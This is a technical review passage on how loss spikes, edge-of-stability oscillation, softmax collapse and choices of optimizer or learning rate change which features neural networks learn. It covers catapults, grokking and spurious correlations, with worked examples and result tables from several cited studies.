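Researchers can test whether instability changes what a network learns from real data by starting or stopping the instability at a chosen step and comparing the result with a run that continued unchanged. Full-batch gradient descent suits these experiments because nothing in it is random after the starting weights are set. Two copies of a run with the same settings would stay identical, so any difference between them comes from the intervention. However, most of these experiments change the learning rate, which can have effects besides starting or stopping instability. Newer experiments instead repair a rounding error that causes one kind of loss spike.

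### Setting off spikes with a higher learning rate

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, deliberately set off catapults. They trained small image networks by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate above the critical rate, the rate at which the current sharpness equals the stability threshold. The loss spiked and came back down, leaving the network in a flatter region with a higher critical rate. Raising the learning rate again set off another catapult. After several rounds, training converged at a learning rate that would have made it diverge if used from the start.

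The spikes affected only a small part of what the networks were learning. For n training examples, the tangent kernel is an n × n matrix, and each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of errors across the examples. One step at learning rate η multiplies the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ by about 1 − 2ηλ/n. One network had a critical learning rate of 3.6 and trained at a rate of 6. The factor for its top pattern was about −2.3 at first, so the error along that pattern grew. For a pattern with half the eigenvalue, the factor was −0.67, so the error shrank. When Zhu and colleagues measured this on 128 photographs, the spike appeared in the top five patterns, and the error along all the others fell almost steadily. The loss recovers so quickly after a spike because most of what the network has learned is still in place.

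Under SGD, each batch has its own critical rate, so a learning rate that is safe for the whole dataset can be too high for a particular batch. In three kinds of small network, the learning rate exceeded the current batch's critical rate on between 95% and 97% of the steps that raised the loss.

Zhu and colleagues then asked whether catapults change the features that a network uses. Their measure starts from the slopes of the output f with respect to each component of the input x, which show how strongly the network responds to each component. Multiplying this list of slopes by itself gives a matrix, and averaging the matrix over the training inputs gives the average gradient outer product:

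G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

If G* is the same matrix for the true function behind the labels, the alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two:

Tr(GᵀG*) / (‖G‖·‖G*‖)

One of their synthetic targets was the product x₁x₂. If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the first two diagonal entries of G* are 1 and all other entries are 0. With ten inputs, a network that responded equally to all of them would have an alignment of 0.45, and one that responded equally to x₁ and x₂ and ignored the rest would have an alignment of 1.

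In full-batch runs, test error fell and alignment rose as the number of catapults increased. With SGD, smaller batches produced more catapults, and the same pattern appeared. These are the results on one synthetic dataset:

| Batch size | Test loss | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (full batch) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

But batch size changes more than the number of spikes. One pass through 2,000 examples takes one update at the largest batch size and 400 at the smallest, and smaller batches give much noisier gradients. As a control, Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison at one-twentieth of the learning rate, where they expected no catapults. Batch size had little effect on test performance at that lower rate, so noisy gradients don't help at every learning rate.

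The control doesn't rule out noise as the cause, because the effect of noise also depends on the learning rate. In the theory of diagonal networks, random gradient swings of ±0.3 (after multiplying by the learning rate) shrink a weight by 9% every two steps. At one-twentieth of the learning rate, the swings are ±0.015 and the shrinkage is only 0.02%. A low learning rate therefore removes both the catapults and nearly all of this noise effect. The full-batch runs avoid this problem, but in those runs the learning rate went up.

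The benefit also depended on the task. More catapults came with better features when the true function varied in only a few directions, but when it varied in every direction, catapults did not improve alignment or test performance as they had on the other tasks. As in the theoretical examples, instability helped when the solutions it favoured happened to suit the data.

### Neurons that converge after a spike

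In *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, Li, Xu and Zhang (2024) trained small networks to fit a curve with one input, using the same starting weights at a low and a high learning rate. Only the high rate produced a loss spike. By the end of that run, the input weights of many neurons pointed in a few shared directions, which the researchers call condensation. Neurons that point the same way do the same job, so a condensed network is equivalent to a smaller one. The fitted curve from the high-rate run also wiggled less between the data points.

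Li and colleagues chose starting weights in the lazy regime, so the result fits the idea that instability can push a lazy network into learning features. Because they used full-batch training, noise from random batches can't explain the result.

But the two runs had different learning rates throughout, so this was not an intervention within a run. When Li and colleagues tried many learning rates, condensation increased with the rate, and during training it followed the sharpness whether or not there was a spike. Smaller initial weights also gave more condensed networks at a fixed low learning rate, so condensation alone does not show that training was unstable. Li and colleagues accordingly report a correlation between spikes and condensation.

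Their other experiments give a reason not to judge a network by its sharpness. They took a network that generalized poorly and trained it further on the test data, which showed how its weights would have to change for it to do better. Most of the change was in directions where the loss was fairly flat. Moving the weights along only the sharpest directions hardly improved the test loss. So although the sharpest direction determines when training becomes unstable, good generalization may depend in large part on other directions.

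### Features that pull in opposite directions

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) traced the oscillation at the edge of stability to particular training examples. They trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent and picked out the images whose loss changed most from one step to the next. These images fell into pairs of opposing groups. One group showed planes against a blue sky, and its opposite showed other things against a blue sky. Another pair contained cars and trucks with prominent wheels and headlights. Similar pairs appeared in text, where a colon often comes before either "the" or a line break.

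Early in training, a network can detect a blue background but cannot yet tell a bird from a plane. Since most CIFAR-10 images with a bright sky show planes, predicting "plane" for such images is a quick way to lower the loss. The network settles on a compromise between the sky images that show planes and those that don't. As training strengthens its features, small changes in how it uses the sky feature affect the loss more, so the sharpness rises. At the edge of stability, one step makes "plane" more likely for every image with sky and the next makes it less likely, so the loss is high on one group and then on the other. The two groups are a small part of the data, so the total loss appears steady until the swings become very large, and then it spikes.

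The swings can also weaken the feature that causes them. When the weights swing towards "sky means plane", images of birds against the sky have a very high loss, and their gradients dominate the next step. Those gradients push the network towards a weaker sky feature, which would have raised the loss less. To check this, Rosenfeld and Risteski fed a plain sky-coloured image into the network during training. The network's internal response to the image grew quickly at first, then slowly shrank while the predictions oscillated.

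They also trained a second type of network at a normal learning rate and at a very low one that kept it away from the edge of stability. The two runs behaved very similarly until the normal run reached that edge. Its response to opposing features then slowly shrank as it oscillated, while the response in the low-rate run kept growing. The learning rates differed from the start, but this mattered only once one run became unstable, so the comparison is almost as informative as splitting a single run.

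This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that instability reduces reliance on a spurious correlation. However, Rosenfeld and Risteski measured the size of the network's response, not how often it misclassified a bird in front of a blue sky. They also identified the opposing groups by eye. And some opposing features are not spurious, such as wheels and headlights, which also oscillated but are useful for recognizing vehicles.

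### Splitting a run at the edge of stability

Kwag and colleagues tested this observation in a controlled experiment. Their main network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons and learned to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained it on the full dataset with squared error and a learning rate of 0.01. When the sharpness first reached the threshold of 200, they split the run into two branches. One branch kept the learning rate and stayed at the edge of stability. The other halved it, which raised the threshold to 400, and trained stably until its sharpness reached that value. They compared the branches at equal values of learning rate times steps, so the branch with the lower rate took twice as many steps.

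They followed four groups of 50 training examples:

- Inliers are typical images close to the average image of their class.
- Boundary points are images whose nearest neighbours are an even mix of cars and trucks.
- Input-outliers are typical images that the researchers shifted far away from the other class, keeping the correct label.
- Output-outliers are typical images with the wrong label.

Across five seeds, staying at the edge of stability typically lowered the loss faster on both kinds of outlier and more slowly on inliers and boundary points. The output-outliers had wrong labels, so learning them faster meant memorizing those labels sooner.

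The self-stabilization theory explains how one group can gain while another loses. A group gains from the extra drift at the edge, −(α/β)∇λ₁, if moving towards lower sharpness also lowers that group's loss. In the earlier example with two weights, ordinary descent moved them by (3, 4) per unit of learning rate, and the drift reduced this to (3, 0). Suppose the data consist of two equal groups, A with loss gradient (−3, 2) and B with loss gradient (−3, −10), which average to the example's (−3, −4). Ordinary descent lowers A's loss at a rate of 1 and B's at a rate of 49. At the edge, both fall at a rate of 9, so A learns nine times as fast as under ordinary descent, although the average loss falls more slowly.

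Computing this effect exactly requires third derivatives of the loss, so Kwag and colleagues mostly used a simpler measure: they projected each group's gradient onto the sharpest direction and squared the result. When they also computed the exact quantity, the same group ranked highest on both measures at 77% of the checkpoints, compared with 25% expected by chance. The simpler measure is large when a group's gradient points along the sharpest direction and has not shrunk to near zero, and they tested these two conditions separately.

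In the main experiment, the researchers shifted all the input-outliers of a class in the same direction, so their gradients reinforced each other. As training approached the edge, this group's gradient became almost parallel to the sharpest direction. In a second version, they shifted each image just as far but in its own random direction. The gradients partly cancelled, and the group's influence on the sharpest direction fell about tenfold. Most of the group's advantage also disappeared, so it depended mostly on the examples being unusual in the same way.

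Kwag and colleagues then replaced squared error with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy gradient for an example nearly vanishes once the network confidently predicts that example's label. The input-outliers' gradients still pointed along the sharpest direction but became too small to matter, so that group lost its advantage. The mislabelled images kept large gradients because the network's predictions still didn't match their labels, and they became the only group to benefit from staying at the edge of stability. Language models also train with cross-entropy, so a similar effect would speed up the memorization of errors in their data, but nobody has shown this in a language model.

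The pattern also appeared in the ordinary training images. Before the edge, an image's distance from its class average was almost unrelated to how well its gradient aligned with the sharpest direction (rank correlation of −0.11). At the edge, the correlation was 0.39, so unusual images tended to align more. The correlation later turned negative as the sharpest direction rotated towards more typical images, so the group that benefits can change during a run.

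A smaller experiment suggests that the edge of stability acts on features that already exist. Kwag and colleagues trained a network of 50 neurons on points in a plane, eight of which they had shifted in the same direction. Two neurons came to respond to most of these eight points and almost nothing else, much like the specialized neurons in Liang and colleagues' work on memorization. Both neurons had specialized before the sharpness reached the threshold. Once it did, the loss on those eight points oscillated strongly.

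### Does the shift affect new data?

Faster learning on some training examples matters more if it changes how the network handles new inputs. Kwag and colleagues tested this on a harder task, telling cats from dogs. With the same shift as before, boundary points were now farthest from their class average, and they gained most from the edge. With a much larger shift, the input-outliers again gained most.

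The researchers first measured adversarial robustness, which is how well a network resists tiny image changes chosen to fool it. They used 50 test images near the boundary between the classes. The branch that stayed at the edge was more robust than the branch that left it when boundary points had gained most in training, but less robust when input-outliers had gained most.

They also measured the loss on test images shifted far outside the normal range. The branch that stayed at the edge had the lower loss when input-outliers had gained most in training, and the branch that left had the lower loss when boundary points had gained most. In both tests, staying at the edge helped on new data similar to the group it had favoured, and the advantage reversed when the training data changed. Each result comes from a single seed, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. The results are still a reason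 to be cautious about experiments that find instability good or bad for robustness in general, because those findings may depend on a few dozen unusual training examples.

The effect on training examples also appeared in several other settings with two classes. It occurred with momentum, with batches of 128, and in convolutional networks, although there mislabelled images sometimes gained more than shifted ones. But the effect weakened with more classes. On small images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the input-outliers gained from training at the edge of stability when there were two or three classes. With five or ten, every group did better after training left the edge. Kwag and colleagues suggest that several steep directions then compete, so no group dominates the instability. It is therefore risky to extend the two-class result to language models, which choose among tens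 of thousands of possible next words. Kwag and colleagues also left out Adam because it keeps changing the effective curvature.

### Slingshots and delayed generalization

In some tasks, instability seems to determine whether a network generalizes at all. The usual example is grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and learns the general rule only much later. Researchers often study grokking with modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock.

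Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a small Transformer on modular division using Adam without weight decay. The model fitted the training examples after about 300 steps but began to improve on new ones only after 100,000. Late in training, the run went through repeated cycles, which the researchers named slingshots. In each cycle, the weights of the last layer grew rapidly, the loss spiked, and then the growth stopped. The internal features hardly changed while the weights grew but changed quickly at the spike, and accuracy on new examples often jumped at the same point.

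They then removed the slingshots by changing ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the denominator of its update to avoid dividing by zero. With ε at 10⁻⁵, far above the usual 10⁻⁸, the network had still not generalized after 500,000 steps. In their experiments without weight decay, networks almost never grokked unless slingshots occurred.

ε also affects how fast the network learns between spikes, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that the spikes caused generalization. If a weight has a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, Adam moves it by half the learning rate at each step when ε = 10⁻⁸, but by only about a thousandth of the learning rate when ε = 10⁻⁵. Late in training, when gradients are tiny, a network with the larger ε may fail to generalize simply because its weights have almost stopped changing.

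Thilak and colleagues also found that the spikes were unnecessary. With weight decay, the same network reached similar accuracy on new examples much sooner and without clear slingshots. Normalizing the last layer's weights and inputs also gave stable training and similar accuracy. In all the successful runs, something limited the growth of the weights, and the researchers suggested that this limit might matter most.

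### When rounding stops a network from generalizing

Later work traced the problem to the computation of the loss. Let m be the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the others. The probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the gradient for its logit is this probability minus 1. As the network becomes more confident, m grows, and once it exceeds about 16.6, 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + e^(−m) to 1. The computed gradient for the right answer is then zero, while the gradients for the wrong answers remain slightly positive. With three logits of 9, −9 and −9, for example, m is about 17.3, and standard software returns a loss of zero.

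Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named this softmax collapse and showed that it can prevent grokking. They trained networks on modular addition without weight decay and counted how many examples had collapsed. Accuracy on new examples stopped improving when the collapse began. Both happened later when they computed the loss with 64 bits and earlier with 16. When they artificially set the gradient for the right answer to zero, generalization stopped in much the same way.

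The margins become so large because, once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a constant greater than one lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Scaling up the weights has this effect in many networks, and Prieto and colleagues found that the gradient soon pointed largely in that direction. The network therefore became more confident without learning anything new, and rounding eventually prevented any further learning.

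"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" tests two remedies for the collapse. StableMax replaces the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly. With it, networks that had remained at chance level on new examples generalized without weight decay. The other remedy removes the part of each gradient that only scales the weights up or down, and networks trained this way generalized without the long delay. In these tasks, a numerical fix determined whether a network memorized its training examples or learned the rule behind them. But both remedies also change the course of training before any collapse occurs, so the comparison between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic better isolates the effect of rounding error.

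### Removing the spikes by repairing the loss

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) connected softmax collapse to slingshots. Computing only the loss in 64-bit precision, while keeping the network in 32-bit, made the spikes disappear. Slingshots are therefore a different kind of instability from the oscillation at the edge of stability, although both make the loss jump.

In exact arithmetic, the gradients for the logits add up to zero. After the collapse they don't, because the gradient for the right answer is missing. The imbalance pushes the average weights of the last layer and the average features feeding into it in opposite directions, and each makes the other grow faster. Eventually some example's margin falls back below the limit, and its missing gradient returns. By then, Adam's running average of squared gradients has become tiny, so the next update is about 40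 times larger than before, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing.

On modular division, accuracy on new examples rose at each spike and eventually reached 100%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the spikes helped by pushing the network away from its current solution. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found that spikes could also hurt. They rewrote the loss so that it never adds the tiny number to 1. This preserves the right answer's gradient without changing the learning rate, the data or the network.

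In one task, a network had to compute a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay or normalization before its output. The standard and corrected versions performed alike until about step 1,250, when both were right on 61% of new examples. Then the standard version had a spike and its accuracy fell to 23%, while the corrected version's rose to 85%. On an addition task with weight decay, the corrected version reached 100% and the standard version averaged 94%.

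Barron and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in the other fixes that control the size of each network's weights. If normalization comes just before the output and there is no weight decay, larger weights in the earlier layers don't change the output, but they make each update smaller relative to the weights. In such a network, a spike enlarges the weights and so acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate, which can help. If weight decay already limits the weights, or if there is neither weight decay nor normalization, the spike only does damage.

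They also compared several repairs on the addition task. The table gives the average accuracy of four versions on new examples, for two values of Adam's ε. All four used 32-bit arithmetic. The zero-sum projection, which Liu and colleagues had used to stop the spikes, subtracts the average gradient from each logit's gradient so that the gradients add up to zero again.

| Loss computation | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² |
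|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3% | 96.4% |
| Corrected by Barron and colleagues | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Zero-sum projection | 97.9% | 48.9% |
| StableMax | 97.3% | 95.6% |

The projection removed the spikes, but at the smaller ε the network got less than half of the new examples right, much worse than the standard version, which still had spikes. With 31 possible answers, the projection restores only 1/31 of the right answer's missing gradient, so learning stalls. An engineer could not tell from the smoothness of the loss curve which of these fixes let the network generalize.

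Liu and colleagues found that batch normalization directly before the last layer removed the slingshots, because it subtracts the average feature that would otherwise grow. Layer normalization, which rescales each example separately, made them start sooner when used in the same position.

Softmax collapse also occurs in language models, but its importance there is unclear. In a model with 110 million weights, Liu and colleagues found that about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each step had a loss of exactly zero because they were highly predictable, such as the end of "example.org". Computing the loss more precisely had kept the logits smaller in image networks, but it did not in this model, where the average logit after 100,000 steps was 498 with 64-bit precision and 183 with 32-bit. Barron and colleagues say that the extreme margins they studied are uncommon in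 standard large-scale training.

### What splitting a run can separate

In a sweep, every run starts from scratch with a different setting. If the runs with a high learning rate end up relying on different features, the cause could be instability late in training or something in the first hundred steps. Splitting a run removes this ambiguity because both branches have the same history up to the split, and it also shows when a difference begins. Kwag and colleagues found that the gap between their branches was smaller when they split the run long after it had reached the edge of stability, which a sweep comparing only finished networks could not have revealed.

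Halving the learning rate changes the size of every step as well as the stability threshold. This is probably a minor problem in full-batch training. Below the threshold, runs at different learning rates follow nearly the same path if they cover the same distance, as Rosenfeld and Risteski's runs did until one became unstable, so a lower rate should matter mainly by keeping the run stable. Kwag and colleagues add that if every group's loss would fall under ordinary descent, a slower pace alone could not help some groups and hurt others. That condition may fail for mislabelled images, because learning the correct labels of similar images can raise the loss on the mislabelled ones. Matching the branches by distance is therefore a better safeguard than relying on that condition, although it works less well with random batches, where a lower learning rate also reduces the effect of noise.

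The arithmetic repairs avoid changing the learning rate, but they prevent both a spike and the loss of the gradient for the network's right answers, so the effects of the two problems are hard to separate. In Barron and colleagues' experiment, the suddenness of the fall from 61% to 23% suggests that the spike caused it. The missing gradient could still explain part of the gap that remained afterwards.

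None of these experiments shows whether a brief unstable episode has a lasting effect. Kwag and colleagues' second branch kept its lower learning rate, so the two branches never returned to the same conditions. A direct test would restore the original rate after a few hundred steps and continue both branches on the same data. The episode would have had a lasting effect if the branches still relied on different features much later, and if that difference was larger than the one between runs with different seeds.

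## Sweeps over learning rate, optimizer and initial weight scale

A sweep isolates causes less well than a split run, but it can vary settings that can't be changed partway through a run, such as the size of the initial weights. Researchers have also used sweeps on larger networks and more realistic data. These sweeps show that several settings engineers tune for stability and speed also affect which features a network relies on, but it is much less clear whether instability is the reason.

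### Learning rate and spurious correlations

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained networks on data in which two features predict the label. The core feature always matches the label. The spurious feature is easier to learn, but it conflicts with the label in a small share of the training examples and is unrelated to it in the test data.

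| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Conflicting training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether a long string of bits has an odd number of 1s | The same for a shorter string | 10% |
| Moon-star | Shape of the object | Its position in the image | 10% |
| Colored MNIST | Shape of a handwritten digit | Its colour | 2.5% |
| Double MNIST | Digit on the left | Brighter digit on the right | 2.5% |
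| MNIST-CIFAR | Object in a photograph | Handwritten digit next to it | 10% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object in a photograph | Type of image distortion | 10% |

On Colored MNIST, a network that used only colour would get 97.5% of the training images right but about 10% of the test images. In most of the experiments, Barsbey and colleagues kept the learning rate constant within each run and trained until the network classified every training image correctly. They tried higher rates until a run diverged or lost much of its accuracy, so the sweep covers only rates at which training still worked.

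Accuracy on the unbiased test data rose with the learning rate. For ResNet18, an image network with 18 layers, average accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% on Colored MNIST and from 26.2% to 47.5% on MNIST-CIFAR. Among the runs with ordinary SGD, the largest effect was on Double MNIST, where the 50-layer version's accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 95.7%. Accuracy on the training data did not reveal these differences.

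The effect was much smaller in simple networks without convolutional layers. Their accuracy ranged only from 72.7% to 76.1% on Colored MNIST, and from 35.2% to 35.4% on a version of MNIST-CIFAR with 25% conflicting examples. So a result from one architecture may not hold for another, even on the same task.

Barsbey and colleagues also measured how strongly individual neurons in the last hidden layer responded to the core feature. Let p be a neuron's average activation on its favourite class, q its average activation on the other classes, and r the share of images in its favourite class that activate it at all. The neuron's selectivity is then:

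r(p − q)/(p + q)

A neuron with p = 3, q = 1 and r = 0.8 scores 0.4. The test images break the link between colour and digit, so a neuron that responds only to colour scores close to zero. For ResNet18 on Colored MNIST, average selectivity ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 and rose with the learning rate.

The pattern also held for natural photographs, though the effect was smaller. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision Transformer on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour and gender are correlated. They measured accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender where the model did worst. This accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% and again improved at higher learning rates.

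Ordinary photo collections don't have labels showing which features are spurious, so Barsbey and colleagues estimated how much each pixel contributed to a prediction and used a second model to locate the background. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained with a higher learning rate relied less on the background. The researchers suggest that high learning rates help on standard benchmarks partly because those benchmarks contain hidden spurious correlations.

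The high learning rate mattered mainly at the start. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, networks began at a rate of 0.1 and dropped to 0.001 at different points. Those that reached the lower rate by step 1,000, after two passes through the data, kept nearly all the benefit of staying at 0.1 throughout. Early training can therefore have a lasting effect on performance. But good test accuracy has many possible causes, so nobody could infer from it that the rate had once been high, and it does not yet count as a trace.

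### Confident mistakes

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to the conflicting examples. At any learning rate, the network first learns the spurious feature, so it misclassifies these examples. At a high rate, the weights and logits then grow quickly, and the network becomes very confident in those wrong answers. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the conflicting examples come to dominate the gradient.

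For example, suppose a two-class batch contains 40 images, one of which conflicts with the spurious feature. The network follows that feature on every image, and the logit of its chosen class always exceeds the other by a margin m. If m = 1, each ordinary image has a loss of 0.31 and the conflicting image has a loss of 1.31, which is 10% of the total. If m = 5, the loss on each ordinary image falls to 0.007, while the loss on the conflicting image rises to 5.01, or 95% of the total. The conflicting image's share of the gradients on the logits rises from about 7% to 79%. The network makes the same mistake in both cases, but at the larger margin most of the gradient comes from the one image that contradicts the spurious feature.

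At a low learning rate, the logits grow slowly and this pressure is weaker. The network can then memorize the conflicting examples individually and keep using the spurious feature for everything else.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational. Networks did better on the unbiased test when conflicting examples had at some point made up a larger share of the batch loss. Barsbey and colleagues also tracked single neurons and saw large updates reduce those neurons' reliance on the spurious feature. A more direct test would enlarge the logits while keeping the learning rate low.

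Rosenfeld and Risteski give a similar account of the sky feature, in which exceptions to a simple rule produce large gradients that weaken the rule. But their account depends on oscillation at the edge of stability, whereas logits can grow large in a run that never becomes unstable. Barsbey and colleagues compare the large updates to catapults but did not track whether these updates occurred when a run crossed its stability threshold.

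### How this fits earlier findings

An earlier experiment also found that low learning rates encourage shortcuts. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate in Training Neural Networks*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) added to CIFAR-10 images a small patch that helped predict the label. A network with a low initial rate memorized the patch right away and later did worse on images without it. A network with a high initial rate did not learn the patch until the rate was lowered.

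In both studies, a high learning rate reduced reliance on a shortcut, but at different points in training. In the 2019 experiment, the high rate kept the network from learning the patch. In the newer experiments, networks learned the spurious feature at either rate, and a high rate later weakened their reliance on it. The kind of shortcut may explain the difference. The patch stood for a pattern that is reliable but hard to fit, so large, noisy steps could prevent the network from learning it. Colour is easy to fit, and networks learn it even with large steps.

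Barsbey and colleagues also tested the idea that large steps lead to sparse features, which Andriushchenko and colleagues had proposed in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*. High learning rates made fewer neurons active, but some of them improved unbiased accuracy without making the activations sparser. In these networks, sparsity therefore looks more like a by-product of large steps than the reason they help.

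### One setting, three effects

Barsbey and colleagues' sweep does not show whether the lower stability threshold causes the effect, because a higher learning rate also strengthens batch noise and moves the weights farther.

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) explains that, in a standard approximation of SGD, the strength of the batch noise depends on η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. The table uses this ratio to compare four hypothetical runs. The distance is the learning rate times the number of steps.

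| Run | Rate η | Batch B | Steps | Threshold 2/η | Noise η/B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Higher rate | 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 20 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Smaller batch | 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 | 200 | 0.001 | 100 |
| Higher rate, larger batch, fewer steps | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.0001 | 100 |

A normal sweep compares the first two rows, which differ in all three respects. The last row uses the same amount of data as the baseline and differs from it only in its threshold. If a network trained with the last row's settings relied on the same features as the baseline, noise or distance would more likely explain the effect of a higher rate. If it resembled the higher-rate run, instability would be a stronger candidate. This comparison would still be imperfect, because under SGD the sharpness at which training becomes unstable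 also depends on the batch size.

Barsbey and colleagues varied several other settings on ResNet18. The table gives the lowest and highest unbiased accuracy in each sweep. L1 and L2 penalties discourage large weights, and focal loss makes hard examples count more. Sharpness-aware minimization searches directly for flat regions of the loss.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
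| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 24.3–47.5% |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3% | 26.0–46.2% |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2% | 25.9–46.4% |
| L1 penalty | 72.9–90.3% | 24.7–46.1% |
| L2 penalty | 71.7–89.7% | 24.2–47.1% |
| Focal loss | 68.2–91.8% | 25.9–40.4% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 68.7–91.0% | 26.3–34.1% |

Changing the batch size reduced reliance on the spurious feature nearly as much as raising the learning rate did, as one would expect if noise were important. Instability could also explain this result, because Zhu and colleagues found that smaller batches set off more catapults. The main advantage of a high learning rate was that it produced highly accurate networks that kept working after the researchers removed some of their neurons. Adding an L2 penalty at a high learning rate raised accuracy on Colored MNIST further, to 94.3%.

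The last row of the table is evidence against an explanation based on flatness alone. Sharpness-aware minimization did about as well as a high learning rate on Colored MNIST, but on MNIST-CIFAR it never got above 34.1%. If flat solutions were enough to make a network use the photograph rather than the digit, a method designed to find them should have done better. However, the method's measure of flatness differs from the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

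### How an optimizer can select a solution

The choice of optimizer can also affect which of many good solutions a network reaches. Pascanu and colleagues distinguish the functions that a network can represent, which the architecture determines, from those that training can reach. The latter also depend on the optimizer, because it determines the path that the weights take from their starting point.

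Pascanu and colleagues' main example is Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so it can move several weights to correct the same error, overshoot, and have to move them back. They expected Shampoo to avoid much of this wasted movement and use less of the network's capacity for each task.

Pascanu and colleagues tested this on small networks that learned three tasks in a row. Each task used the same handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different way. They trained the networks from the same starting weights with SGD, AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and Shampoo, tuning each optimizer separately. After the third task, the Shampoo networks had the best average accuracy across the three tasks. Training on each task had stopped when its test error was lowest, so the researchers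 attribute the advantage to less forgetting. The Shampoo network's internal activations also had a lower effective rank, meaning that they varied in fewer independent directions.

In a second experiment, a network learned the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair. Lowering the learning rate didn't help, which suggests that Adam's forgetting didn't come simply from taking steps that were too large. With Shampoo, the network kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs, and its internal features for different digits overlapped less.

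An optimizer can also favour sparse networks by design. Suppose it multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight's current size. If two weights have the same gradient but sizes of 1 and 0.01, the first moves 100 times as far as the second. Small weights therefore tend to stay near zero unless the network has no other way to lower the loss, and engineers can remove many of them afterwards. Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that a different parameterization could have the same effect. But they argue that engineers who fine-tune a pretrained model often can't change its architecture and can still choose the optimizer.

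These experiments are illustrations on very small networks. They support the view that the training procedure matters, but the optimizers would follow different paths even if all the runs were stable.

### Simple and complex features

Some of the clearest differences between optimizers are in how they treat strong and weak gradient signals. Suppose the gradient is 0.9 for a weight tied to a simple feature and 0.1 for a weight tied to a complex one. Gradient descent moves the first weight nine times as far as the second. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so its first step moves both weights by the same amount. Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model, does something similar for whole weight matrices. It splits each matrix's gradient into independent patterns of change and gives them all the same strength.

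In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with Adam relied less on simple spurious features than networks trained with SGD. In one test, a network had to distinguish the digit 0, always shown with a red patch, from the digits 1 and 2, shown with a green one. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam.

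A harder test put handwritten digits above photographs of cars and trucks. The photograph always matched the label, and the digit matched it in 95% of the training images. On the group of test images where each network did worst, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. When Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, these figures rose to 71.0% and 84.7%. So the SGD network had learned a lot about cars and trucks but made almost no use of it. A researcher who examined only a network's internal features could easily have missed how differently the two networks behaved.

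Vasudeva and colleagues also proved, for a simple dataset, that gradient descent learns only the simpler feature while a stripped-down version of Adam learns both. Their proof for gradient descent assumes infinitely small steps, which cannot become unstable, so the preference for simple features doesn't require instability. They also cite earlier findings that Adam tends to reach sharper solutions than SGD, and that flatter solutions can do worse on data unlike the training set. These findings are another reason to doubt that flatness by itself protects against spurious correlations.

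SGD's preference for strong signals can also be useful. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one extra pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a different position for each digit. Both the digit and the pixel predicted the label perfectly, so a network could fit the training data using either one. When tested on images where the two disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often by the end of training, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

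When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger signal and SGD did better than Muon on images without the pixel, but when the pixel was bright, SGD relied on it and Muon did better. This may also explain why Vasudeva and colleagues, who used a larger coloured patch, found SGD more vulnerable. Neither optimizer is generally more robust, because the outcome depends on whether the feature a designer wants is the stronger one, as it did in the theoretical examples of instability.

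Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding a shared rule. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small Transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers, moving forwards by 1, 2 or 3 or backwards by 1 or 3, then tested them on moving backwards by 2. Networks trained with SGD predicted these new sequences nearly as well as the ones that moved forwards by 2, but networks trained with Muon did poorly, although they had learned the training sequences.

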